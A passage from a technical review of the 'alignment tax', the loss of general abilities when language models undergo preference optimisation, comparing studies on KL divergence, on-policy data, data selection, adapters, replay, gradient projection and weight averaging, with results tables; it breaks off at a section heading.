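A large loss can also occur without displacement. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with an added SFT term. The probability of the chosen answers stayed nearly constant, apparently because of the SFT term, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from rejected answers becoming less likely. In tests with eight random seeds, scores fell on average by 0.6 points for extracting details from a filing, 3.5 for writing tool calls, and 30 for sorting questions into five categories.

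The sorting task requires a bare label, while most of the preference pairs favoured answers of roughly 200 words. A clash of formats is therefore a likely cause, although Yuan did not measure it directly. The SFT term kept the chosen answers likely, but this was not enough to protect other tasks. Yuan did not train a version without that term, so we don't know how much worse displacement would have made the results.

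### Distance from the original model

A broader hypothesis is that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's output probabilities overall. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from which attempts succeed. They used no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten far less than those trained with SFT.

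The best predictor of forgetting was a KL divergence on the new task's prompts:

KL( π₀ ‖ π ) = average of log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) over answers from the original model π₀

Forward KL averages over the original model's answers, so it becomes large when training has made that model's usual answers unlikely. The penalty in the preference objective is the reverse KL, which averages over the answers of the model in training.

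To compare predictors of forgetting across many runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier that could already tell even digits from odd ones and recognise clothing. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A quadratic function of forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of change in the weights explained 58%, and the best measure of change in internal activations explained 55%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

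Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose that a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and is wrong otherwise. Discarding its wrong answers and learning from the rest leads to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original is then log 2.5, about 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on demonstrations that all use B leads to log 10, about 2.30, with no gain in accuracy. (Shenfeld and colleagues' proof concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), not the forward KL that predicted best, but in the image experiment the two did almost equally well.)

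SFT can also keep a model close to its original distribution. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier with SFT on the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original model, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This supports their view that forgetting depends more on the distribution the model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it.

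They also trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four objectives to separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from wrong answers.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed, from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

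On-policy data reduced forgetting, but negative examples did not. SimPO was the only preference loss tested, and the setup differed from ordinary preference optimisation because the rejected answers were wrong answers from another model and the loss omitted SimPO's usual division by answer length. The result is a reason to expect offline preference training to cause about as much forgetting as SFT. It leaves open whether DPO's reference model or on-policy pairs would reduce that forgetting.

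### Learning from one's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score across the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows changes in points for the two larger models. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number.

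| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

This contradicts a standard intuition, based on KL divergence, that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the ideal model and π is the model being trained, which penalises π for leaving out anything π* would produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which lets π concentrate on one good region and drop the rest.

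Chen and colleagues resolve the conflict with a simulation in which bell curves represent a model's behaviour. The ideal model has two humps (modes), one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model in training has a single hump, the intuition holds. When each method has covered 90% of the new hump, SFT-style training has lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old hump and the reinforcement-learning version has lost 0.70. If the model starts with two humps, the result reverses. SFT-style training stretches the second hump towards the target and then draws probability away from the old hump, which loses 0.12 of the overlap. The reinforcement-learning version moves the second hump to the target and leaves the old one almost unchanged.

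The argument requires the model to start with a separate hump fairly near the target. When Chen and colleagues moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports the two-hump case with proofs, including a bound on how far the old hump can drift, but its target also contains the old behaviour in the right proportion. Preference optimisation may not meet either condition. A preference for longer or friendlier answers applies to arithmetic questions as much as to chat, so old and new behaviour may not be separable. And if the reward model gives terse correct answers low scores, the target gives them less probability.

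In real models, Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare a model's attempts with one another, reduced the gains but kept forgetting low.

Chen and colleagues also varied when the model wrote the answers used for training. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers at the start of every epoch (a pass over the prompts) reduced forgetting to little or none. This resembles iterative preference optimisation, which suggests that frequent short rounds should do less harm than one long round on stale answers, but they did not test this with preference pairs.

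Their results fit the KL account less well. The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9. Comparing divergences across tasks is risky because the prompts and answers differ so much. But even within MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B diverged more when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers than on its own, and forgot less.

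Other tests also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forward KL divergence on the training data correlated moderately with forgetting on one dataset and often negatively on another. Each correlation was based on only six runs. KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but nobody can yet use it to estimate how much capability a model has lost.

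### The learning-rate challenge

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the answers, but also in the loss and in how much information each answer provides. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the first difference by using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either the student or the teacher can write the text on which they are compared, with everything else unchanged.

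In the main experiments, 1-billion-parameter Llama students learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-parameter teachers. Piskorz and colleagues tried both sources of text, both directions of KL divergence and two learning rates, and measured average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the averages changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points with either source of text. In a finer comparison on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every case.

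When training used forward KL, the lower learning rate barely reduced accuracy on the new tasks, which was 71–73% at both rates. With SFT, by contrast, Chen and colleagues had found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but the model never reached the same accuracy, even with more epochs. On-policy text did help in one respect, by making students better at Countdown puzzles harder than those they had trained on.

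The distillation result is the cleaner test of on-policy sampling, but it does not refute *RL's Razor*. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further, so it could cause forgetting through a larger KL divergence. Distillation also trains every student towards the same target, the teacher's probabilities, whereas on-policy training helped in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments by leading to a different solution, closer to the starting model. On-policy sampling may therefore matter only when the task allows more than one solution. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

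### From correct answers to preferences

Most of these experiments used tasks with correct answers, where training can stop changing a model once its answers are correct. Preference training has no such end point, because some answer is always a little better and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens. In Yuan's runs, the average probability per token of the rejected answers fell by a factor of about a million. Sampling from the current model keeps each step close to that model, but does not limit how far the model moves over the whole of training.

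The preference results from earlier sections do not show that on-policy data protects old skills. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, GSM8K scores fell more often in the Instruct models, which learned from their own answers, than in the Base models, which learned from other models' answers. The OpenChat model's score also fell just when its training switched to its own answers. Other parts of the training differed in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of on-policy data. The answers in Meng and colleagues' comparison were also all generated before training, and in Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments, answers generated that way did not prevent forgetting.

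*CroCo* (2026), which applies DPO to multilingual models, provides a cleaner comparison. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. Using answers from a smaller model instead, with everything else fixed, limited the gains to at most 1.7 points but caused no catastrophic forgetting. In this comparison, the source of the answers affected learning more than forgetting.

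DPO may also cause less forgetting than SFT regardless of the data source. *CapTrack* (2026) compares the two on legal and medical data and finds much less forgetting with DPO, including in a control run with matched training conditions, where the average drop was 2.71%. Robustness and default behaviour declined more than factual knowledge. This seems to conflict with the finding that SimPO causes forgetting similar to SFT's. Differences in the loss function, the data or the learning rate could explain the discrepancy.

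Of the possible causes, the learning rate has the most direct support in preference optimisation, because Meng and colleagues varied it in SimPO runs that changed nothing else. However, a high rate damaged Llama's arithmetic and not Gemma's.

### Abilities that remain but no longer appear

All these accounts start from a lower test score, which does not prove that the model has lost the ability. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model may misidentify the task a prompt calls for. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the argument, a model contains a mixture of behaviours and infers the wrong one after fine-tuning, but can recover with a carefully selected prompt. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) likewise divides performance into "task alignment" and "underlying knowledge", and attributes many sudden drops to the former.

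For preference optimisation, this would mean that a model trained to give pleasant conversational answers responds to a word problem as if it were part of a conversation. Some of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. For example, the SimPO checkpoint's drop in MMLU score nearly disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed how training can hide knowledge without erasing it. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers lay in different regions of the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers that all lay in B's region. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The fine-tuning data did not include A, so the facts that came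 back must have survived the collapse.

Early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushed the model towards B's region, which moved the internal representations of all facts in a common direction. This shift masked the answers to A but left the differences between A's facts largely intact. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, the collapse in recall of A disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts while accuracy on new ones stayed the same. But when the new answers were spread over both regions, recall of A and B declined steadily from the start because changes specific to each fact accumulated.

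Preference training could plausibly produce a common shift of this kind, since it favours the same style on nearly every prompt. Longer training might then also erode the representations themselves. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* attributes this slower loss to noise that builds up over many updates. However, both studies used only supervised training.

KL divergence cannot distinguish hidden abilities from erased ones, because the model's outputs change in both cases. A better test is to see what brings the ability back. A hidden ability should return with a different prompt, or after brief training on material that could not have taught it. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), for example, lost mathematical ability returned after training on answer format alone. An erased ability should require relevant training and take about as long to learn as a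 new one. The control is a similar model that never had the ability. If the same prompt or training helps that model just as much, it is teaching the ability rather than uncovering it.

Researchers could apply Palit and colleagues' intervention to preference optimisation by removing the shared direction from a DPO model's weight change and running GSM8K again. If the score recovered while the chat gains remained, that would mean the model had kept its arithmetic ability through DPO training.

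## Which changes to the training data and the loss limit the damage?

Each preference pair adds its own term to the DPO gradient, so leaving out the most disruptive pairs could limit the damage without changing the training method. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, a filter based on this idea. It gives every pair three risk scores before training, adds them up and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

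### Three risk scores

The first score depends on which answer the starting model already prefers. The reference margin is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that it assigns to the two answers:

Δp = (1/|y_w|) · log π_ref(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) · log π_ref(y_l|x)

risk = α · max(0, −Δp) + (1 − α) · max(0, Δp)

Training has to change the weights a lot when the margin is strongly negative, because it must reverse a firm preference. When the margin is strongly positive, the model's preference already matches the label, and Kim and colleagues argue that further training changes the weights but teaches the model little. They set α to 0.25 for Llama, so a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size.

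The squeezing effect, which occurs when training lowers the probability of already unlikely answers, might explain why agreement is the greater danger. When a model strongly favours the chosen answer, the rejected one often has a low probability. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. DPO's weighting of pairs does not explain the difference, because every pair starts with the same weight of β/2, whatever its reference margin.

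The second score is the difference in length. If r_w and r_l are the average changes in log-probability per token since training began, the DPO margin (before multiplying by β) splits into two parts:

r̄ · ( |y_w| − |y_l| ) + ( r_w − r_l ) · ℓ̄

Here r̄ is the mean of r_w and r_l, and ℓ̄ is the mean length. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The second part is zero, but the first is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The loss falls even though the chosen answer has gained no more log-probability per token than the rejected one.

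The third score measures shared vocabulary. TF-IDF represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. Kim and colleagues used it to compare each prompt and chosen answer with material from general tests. They expected pairs with wording closer to that material to interfere more with general abilities.

To check the scores, they sorted Anthropic's public preference data into five equal groups by each score in turn. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group and averaged its results on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. The table gives the loss in that average and the gain in preference accuracy, both in points.

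| Risk group | Margin: loss | Margin: gain | Length: loss | Length: gain | Vocabulary: loss | Vocabulary: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| 5 (highest) | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

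The reference margin predicts forgetting best, but most of the increase in forgetting occurs in the riskiest fifth of the data. That fifth also produces the smallest gain in preference accuracy, so a developer could drop it and lose little accuracy. Length predicts forgetting less consistently. Shared vocabulary does not predict forgetting, which is evidence against the interference argument, but the model learns less about preferences from pairs with more shared vocabulary.

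### The selected 5% and a random 5%

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk, about 2,100 of the 42,537 harmlessness pairs and slightly more helpfulness pairs. They compared this selection with the full data and with a random 5%. All figures are in per cent.

| Model and data | Harmlessness: five-test average | Harmlessness: preference accuracy | Helpfulness: five-test average | Helpfulness: preference accuracy |
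|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 76.86 | 45.25 | 76.86 | 61.64 |
| Full data | 71.44 | 53.92 | 71.51 | 65.40 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 | 74.77 | 64.80 |
| BALIGN 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 | 76.00 | 66.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 81.52 | 44.11 | 81.52 | 62.84 |
| Full data | 80.03 | 52.17 | 79.21 | 66.17 |
| Random 5% | 80.82 | 47.57 | 80.39 | 64.76 |
| BALIGN 5% | 81.39 | 52.48 | 81.14 | 66.23 |

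Much of the retention comes from training on less data. On harmlessness, Llama lost 5.42 points with the full data, 1.08 with the random sample and 0.93 with BALIGN's selection. Every run made three passes in batches of 128, so training on the full data updated the weights about 1,000 times and training on a 5% sample about 50 times. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate at which an earlier Llama model had lost about 20 points on GSM8K with SimPO. Full-data training at a lower rate might have lost much less, which would have made it a harder baseline to beat.

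BALIGN's remaining advantage in retention is fragile. Its lead of 0.15 points over the random sample for Llama on harmlessness is about what one extra HumanEval problem would add to the average. Its leads in the other three comparisons are 0.57 to 1.23 points, and most of each comes from HumanEval, which is a small test. BALIGN scored higher than the random sample on GSM8K in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but lower on IFEval in three. Selection improved preference accuracy more clearly, with BALIGN beating the random sample on harmlessness by 3.8 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen.

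A small dataset does not guarantee retention either. Kim and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs with the lowest loss under auxiliary DPO models. With 5% of the harmlessness data, Llama lost 5.41 points, as much as with the full data, and Qwen lost 3.42, more than twice its loss with the full data. These low-loss pairs may be the ones with large positive reference margins, which would fit the results of the five-group experiment.

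This study measures alignment by preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This does not measure the quality of the answers the model writes, and accuracy can rise while the model becomes less likely to write either answer, because of likelihood displacement. Nobody judged answers generated by the BALIGN models, so it is unknown whether 50 updates made them noticeably more harmless in use.

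### A larger β

Changes to the training itself can be combined with any choice of data. The simplest change is to raise β, which penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. When Kim and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5, larger values tended to preserve more general ability but lower preference accuracy.

The measured effect of changing β can be modest. In DPO results on 22,267 queries, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 increased confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701 and the expected calibration error from 0.370 to 0.389. Calibration was therefore poor even at the higher β. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that the alignment tax does not consistently rise or fall as β increases.

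Keeping a model closer to its reference makes learning slower or weaker. In reasoning experiments, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that a higher β made DPO more stable but could lower its best accuracy, even when the learning rate was tuned to suit. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper conflict in safety training with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but lost general ability. The penalty prevented most of that loss but severely reduced the safety gain, because it pulled the models back towards a less safe reference.

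The best strength also depends on the form of the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several strengths on Qwen3-1.7B and got the best average with a coefficient of 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL. Other values tended to either block learning or worsen forgetting. A β that works in one paper is therefore a poor guide to choosing a value for another method.

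A KL penalty does not explain all of DPO's retention. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares ways of training deliberate biases into models for research. DPO scored 0.09 to 0.12 higher than SFT on the paper's scale for preserving knowledge of the subject. Adding a reverse KL penalty to SFT changed its score by only +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for the three biases tested.

A more selective approach varies the penalty by token. A rejected answer usually contains many harmless words and correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of all of them. *GAW-PO* (2026) estimates which rejected tokens have gradients that align with those of preferred behaviour and penalises them less. As β fell, ordinary DPO deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO remained stable and often improved, so better targeting may reduce the need for a high β.

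### A supervised loss on chosen answers

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen answer counters likelihood displacement, because it gives training a direct reason to keep that answer's probability up:

L = L_DPO − α · (1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x)

ORPO builds the same idea into a single loss without a reference model:

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log( p(y_w|x) / (1 − p(y_w|x)) ) − log( p(y_l|x) / (1 − p(y_l|x)) ) )

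Here p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and p/(1 − p) is the answer's odds. The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, and the second raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected one. According to Xiao and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also added a supervised term to DPO to make training more stable.

In the SimPO comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score fell 14.8 points less after ORPO than after DPO, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate also rose 11.8 points less. That is a much smaller gain in alignment, though the two methods differ in more than ORPO's supervised term.

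The term also protects only the kinds of output that the chosen answers contain. If they are all long conversational replies, imitating them does not help preserve the model's ability to produce short labels or do arithmetic. Yuan's models continued to assign high probability to their chosen answers but still lost 30 points on a sorting task. Developers who want to preserve arithmetic need to include examples of it in the supervised data.

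### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the form that a change to the weights can take. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + B · A

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training can alter 16.8 million numbers independently. With a rank of 16, the low-rank matrices B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. With fewer numbers to change, training has fewer ways to disturb the model's old abilities or teach it new ones.

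*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that, in supervised training, adapters learn less than full training but also forget less. After instruction training on code, models averaged 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities with full training and 0.509 with rank-64 adapters. After instruction training on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.559 with full training and 0.567 with rank-256 adapters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forget less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates.

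Part of LoRA's advantage may come from comparing each method only at its best learning rate for the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the usual result that way. But when the learning rate varied, at least one checkpoint from full training always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. A developer with enough memory for full training could therefore try a lower learning rate first.

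In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adapters with preference training, running DPO on 10,000 safety examples. They also tried two of the remedies discussed below, mixing in general data and projecting the gradient. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests. Higher scores are better on all three tests in the table.

| Model and method | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval |
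|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO with adapters | 87.4 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| DPO with adapters | 69.0 | 73.4 | 61.6 |
| DPO with general data | 46.9 | 73.2 | 62.9 |
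| DPO with projection | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 |

On Llama, adapters recovered more than two thirds of the IFEval loss and gave up a quarter of the safety gain. The result reversed when Sun and colleagues ran SFT before DPO. Llama then scored 43.3 on IFEval with full training and 16.8 with adapters, and its MMLU score fell from 69.0 to 61.2. Qwen showed the same pattern. One reason may be that adapters often use a higher learning rate than full training. Training a small number of parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

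### Replay of general data

Replay mixes earlier or general material into the new training, so that the gradient also directly favours keeping old skills. OpenAI's PPO-ptx did this with pretraining text. Sun and colleagues instead mixed 10,000 UltraFeedback examples into the safety data. With DPO on Llama, this recovered all of the lost performance on MMLU and most of it on IFEval, but it also erased nearly all of the safety gain, leaving StrongReject only 0.7 points above its starting value.

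The choice of replay data could explain this. UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, so training on it may have weakened the refusals that the safety data was meant to train. Pretraining text has no preferred answers, and InstructGPT's labellers liked the PPO-ptx answers about as much as before. General-purpose preference data also does not always preserve general ability. In a similar test, Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences. GSM8K fell from 75.4 to 63.8, barely better than the 62.6 with safety preferences alone, and the model complied with more harmful requests.

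Replay also requires more computing time. In Sun and colleagues' SFT experiment, it raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes and the number of input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million.

### Joint SFT and DPO

If the second stage of training makes a model forget the first, developers can run both at once. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied the combined objective

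λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

They proved that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT never approaches the best value of this objective, however long each stage lasts. The proof uses a simplified model and shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are typical. It also concerns SFT undoing the effects of DPO, which is the reverse of the usual alignment tax.

Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, so Fernando and colleagues alternate between them using one of two methods. ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. MAXRIGHT optimises whichever loss is further from its best achievable value, after weighting by λ. The team trained Llama-3-8B with adapters and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with those in a preference dataset.

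| Method | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.8 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.4 | 84.2 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7 | 85.8 | 75.5 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.4 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.8 |

Joint training improved alignment in these settings, raising the win rate by 18 to 29 points, while MMLU changed by between −0.4 and +2.8. The table has no MMLU score from before training, so it does not show whether any method prevented a loss of knowledge. There was also no test of arithmetic or code. Using both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while alternating between them added little time.

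Joint training can be impractical because it requires the SFT examples and a checkpoint from before SFT, and people who download a finished chat model often have neither.

### Updates that leave general abilities alone

A KL penalty discourages all change, including the change needed for alignment. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead remove only the part of each update that would affect general abilities.

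Sun and colleagues do this with gradients. They compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a few hundred general examples, which gives the direction in which a small step would affect that loss most. They then subtract from the safety gradient g everything that lies along such directions:

g_new = g − U · (Uᵀ · g)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. Suppose g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the step still improves safety but, to a first approximation, leaves the general loss unchanged. The approximation holds only near the current weights, so Sun and colleagues recompute the directions every five steps during DPO. They use two directions, one from helpfulness data and one from truthfulness data.

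On Llama, projection raised the IFEval score after DPO from 41.2 to 63.8 and restored MMLU, but worsened StrongReject by 11.8 points. On Qwen, where DPO had caused little damage, projection improved StrongReject by 9.0 points and lowered MMLU by 0.6.

Their headline figure overstates projection's advantage over plain DPO. The figure is the average relative change across ten tests, which on Llama was a gain of 24.9% for projection and 4.5% for plain DPO. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which projection scored 3.05% and plain DPO 0.25%. Because the original model scored only 1.90%, a few extra correct answers affect the average more than a large change in safety does.

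Niu and colleagues restrict the weights using a layer's inputs instead of its gradients. They run 1,000 general examples through the original model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ) · K = W · K

and the layer gives the same output on those examples as before. Suppose every general input has the form (a, a, 0). Adding (1, −1, 5) to a row of W changes its output on (2, 2, 0) by 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, but changes it on a safety prompt with the input (2, 0, 1) by 7. Real inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused, so the method also permits changes along directions that they use very little. Protection is therefore approximate, and it extends to other questions only if their inputs resemble the sample.

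The next table compares this method, NSPO, with DPO on safety preferences. SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MMLU | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 75.4 | 63.8 | 34.2 |
| DPO | 62.6 | 57.8 | 14.8 |
| NSPO | 76.4 | 63.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 81.7 | 71.7 | 41.9 |
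| DPO | 80.7 | 71.4 | 40.9 |
| NSPO | 82.0 | 71.7 | 19.5 |

Comparing model families only by how much general ability they lose can be misleading. DPO barely lowered Qwen's general scores, but it also barely changed Qwen's safety. NSPO also uses reinforcement learning with a safety classifier as the reward, so its lead over DPO does not come from the restriction alone. GRPO with the same reward is a fairer comparison. NSPO kept both safety and general ability, while adding a KL penalty to GRPO lost much of the safety. NSPO was also faster than GRPO with the penalty (85 seconds per step against 108 on Llama) because it needs no reference model during training.

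Both methods require developers to decide in advance which abilities to protect. The mathematics examples in Niu and colleagues' sample came from the GSM8K dataset, so an unchanged GSM8K score is weak evidence that skills outside the sample were preserved. When Sun and colleagues protected only truthfulness, the SimpleQA score recovered but the IFEval score fell. *OrthAlign* (2025) also requires this choice, because it applies a similar restriction to protect earlier preferences, such as helpfulness, while a model learns new ones. When Niu and colleagues protected more by increasing their sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general scores rose but safety declined, because the model had fewer directions left in which to learn.

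## Does averaging the weights from before and after alignment recover lost abilities?

Replay and projection require developers to choose in advance which abilities to protect. Averaging avoids that choice, because the checkpoint from before alignment already has every ability that alignment might damage. But moving back towards the old weights can also undo the alignment, so averaging is worth doing only if lost abilities return faster than the preference gains disappear.

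### Averaging and its rivals

Later work on this question builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters, on conversations with ChatGPT. This instruction-trained model was the "before" checkpoint. They then aligned it by rejection sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each of ten rounds, they had the model generate 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained it on the highest-reward answer to each prompt.

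As the reward rose, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French got steadily worse. Common sense, measured with four multiple-choice tests, improved at first and then declined. Translation had the widest range of plotted scores, from about 30 BLEU down to about 5. Reading scores ranged from about 17 F1 down to 11, and common-sense scores all fell within a range of about 1.5 percentage points.

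The table lists the remedies they compared.

| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Weight penalty | Penalises the distance between old and new weights | Five strengths each for two distance measures |
| Adapters (LoRA) | Restrict the change to low-rank matrices | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences between old and new output probabilities | Three strengths |
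| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the alignment data | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty, with PPO only | Lowers the reward as the model departs from its start | Three strengths |
| Averaging | Mixes old and new weights after training | Ratios from 0 to 1 |

Every remedy reduced the tax and also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging retained more ability than nearly all the others. Replay was the main exception, since it beat averaging on reading comprehension, though it did worse on translation and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover every ability. By the token counts in their appendix, even the largest replay set held only about 0.13% of the pretraining text. (The paper itself gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another.)

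The comparison probably favours averaging a little. For the penalties, adapters and distillation, the researchers first ran ordinary rejection sampling and saved the best answers, then trained the starting checkpoint on those answers with the remedy added. Later research found that training on another model's answers can increase forgetting, so this may have made the other methods perform worse. Averaging also produces a whole curve of results from one training run, whereas each penalty setting needs a new run. That is an advantage for a developer, but it also gives averaging more chances to show a good result in a plot.

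### The feature-diversity argument

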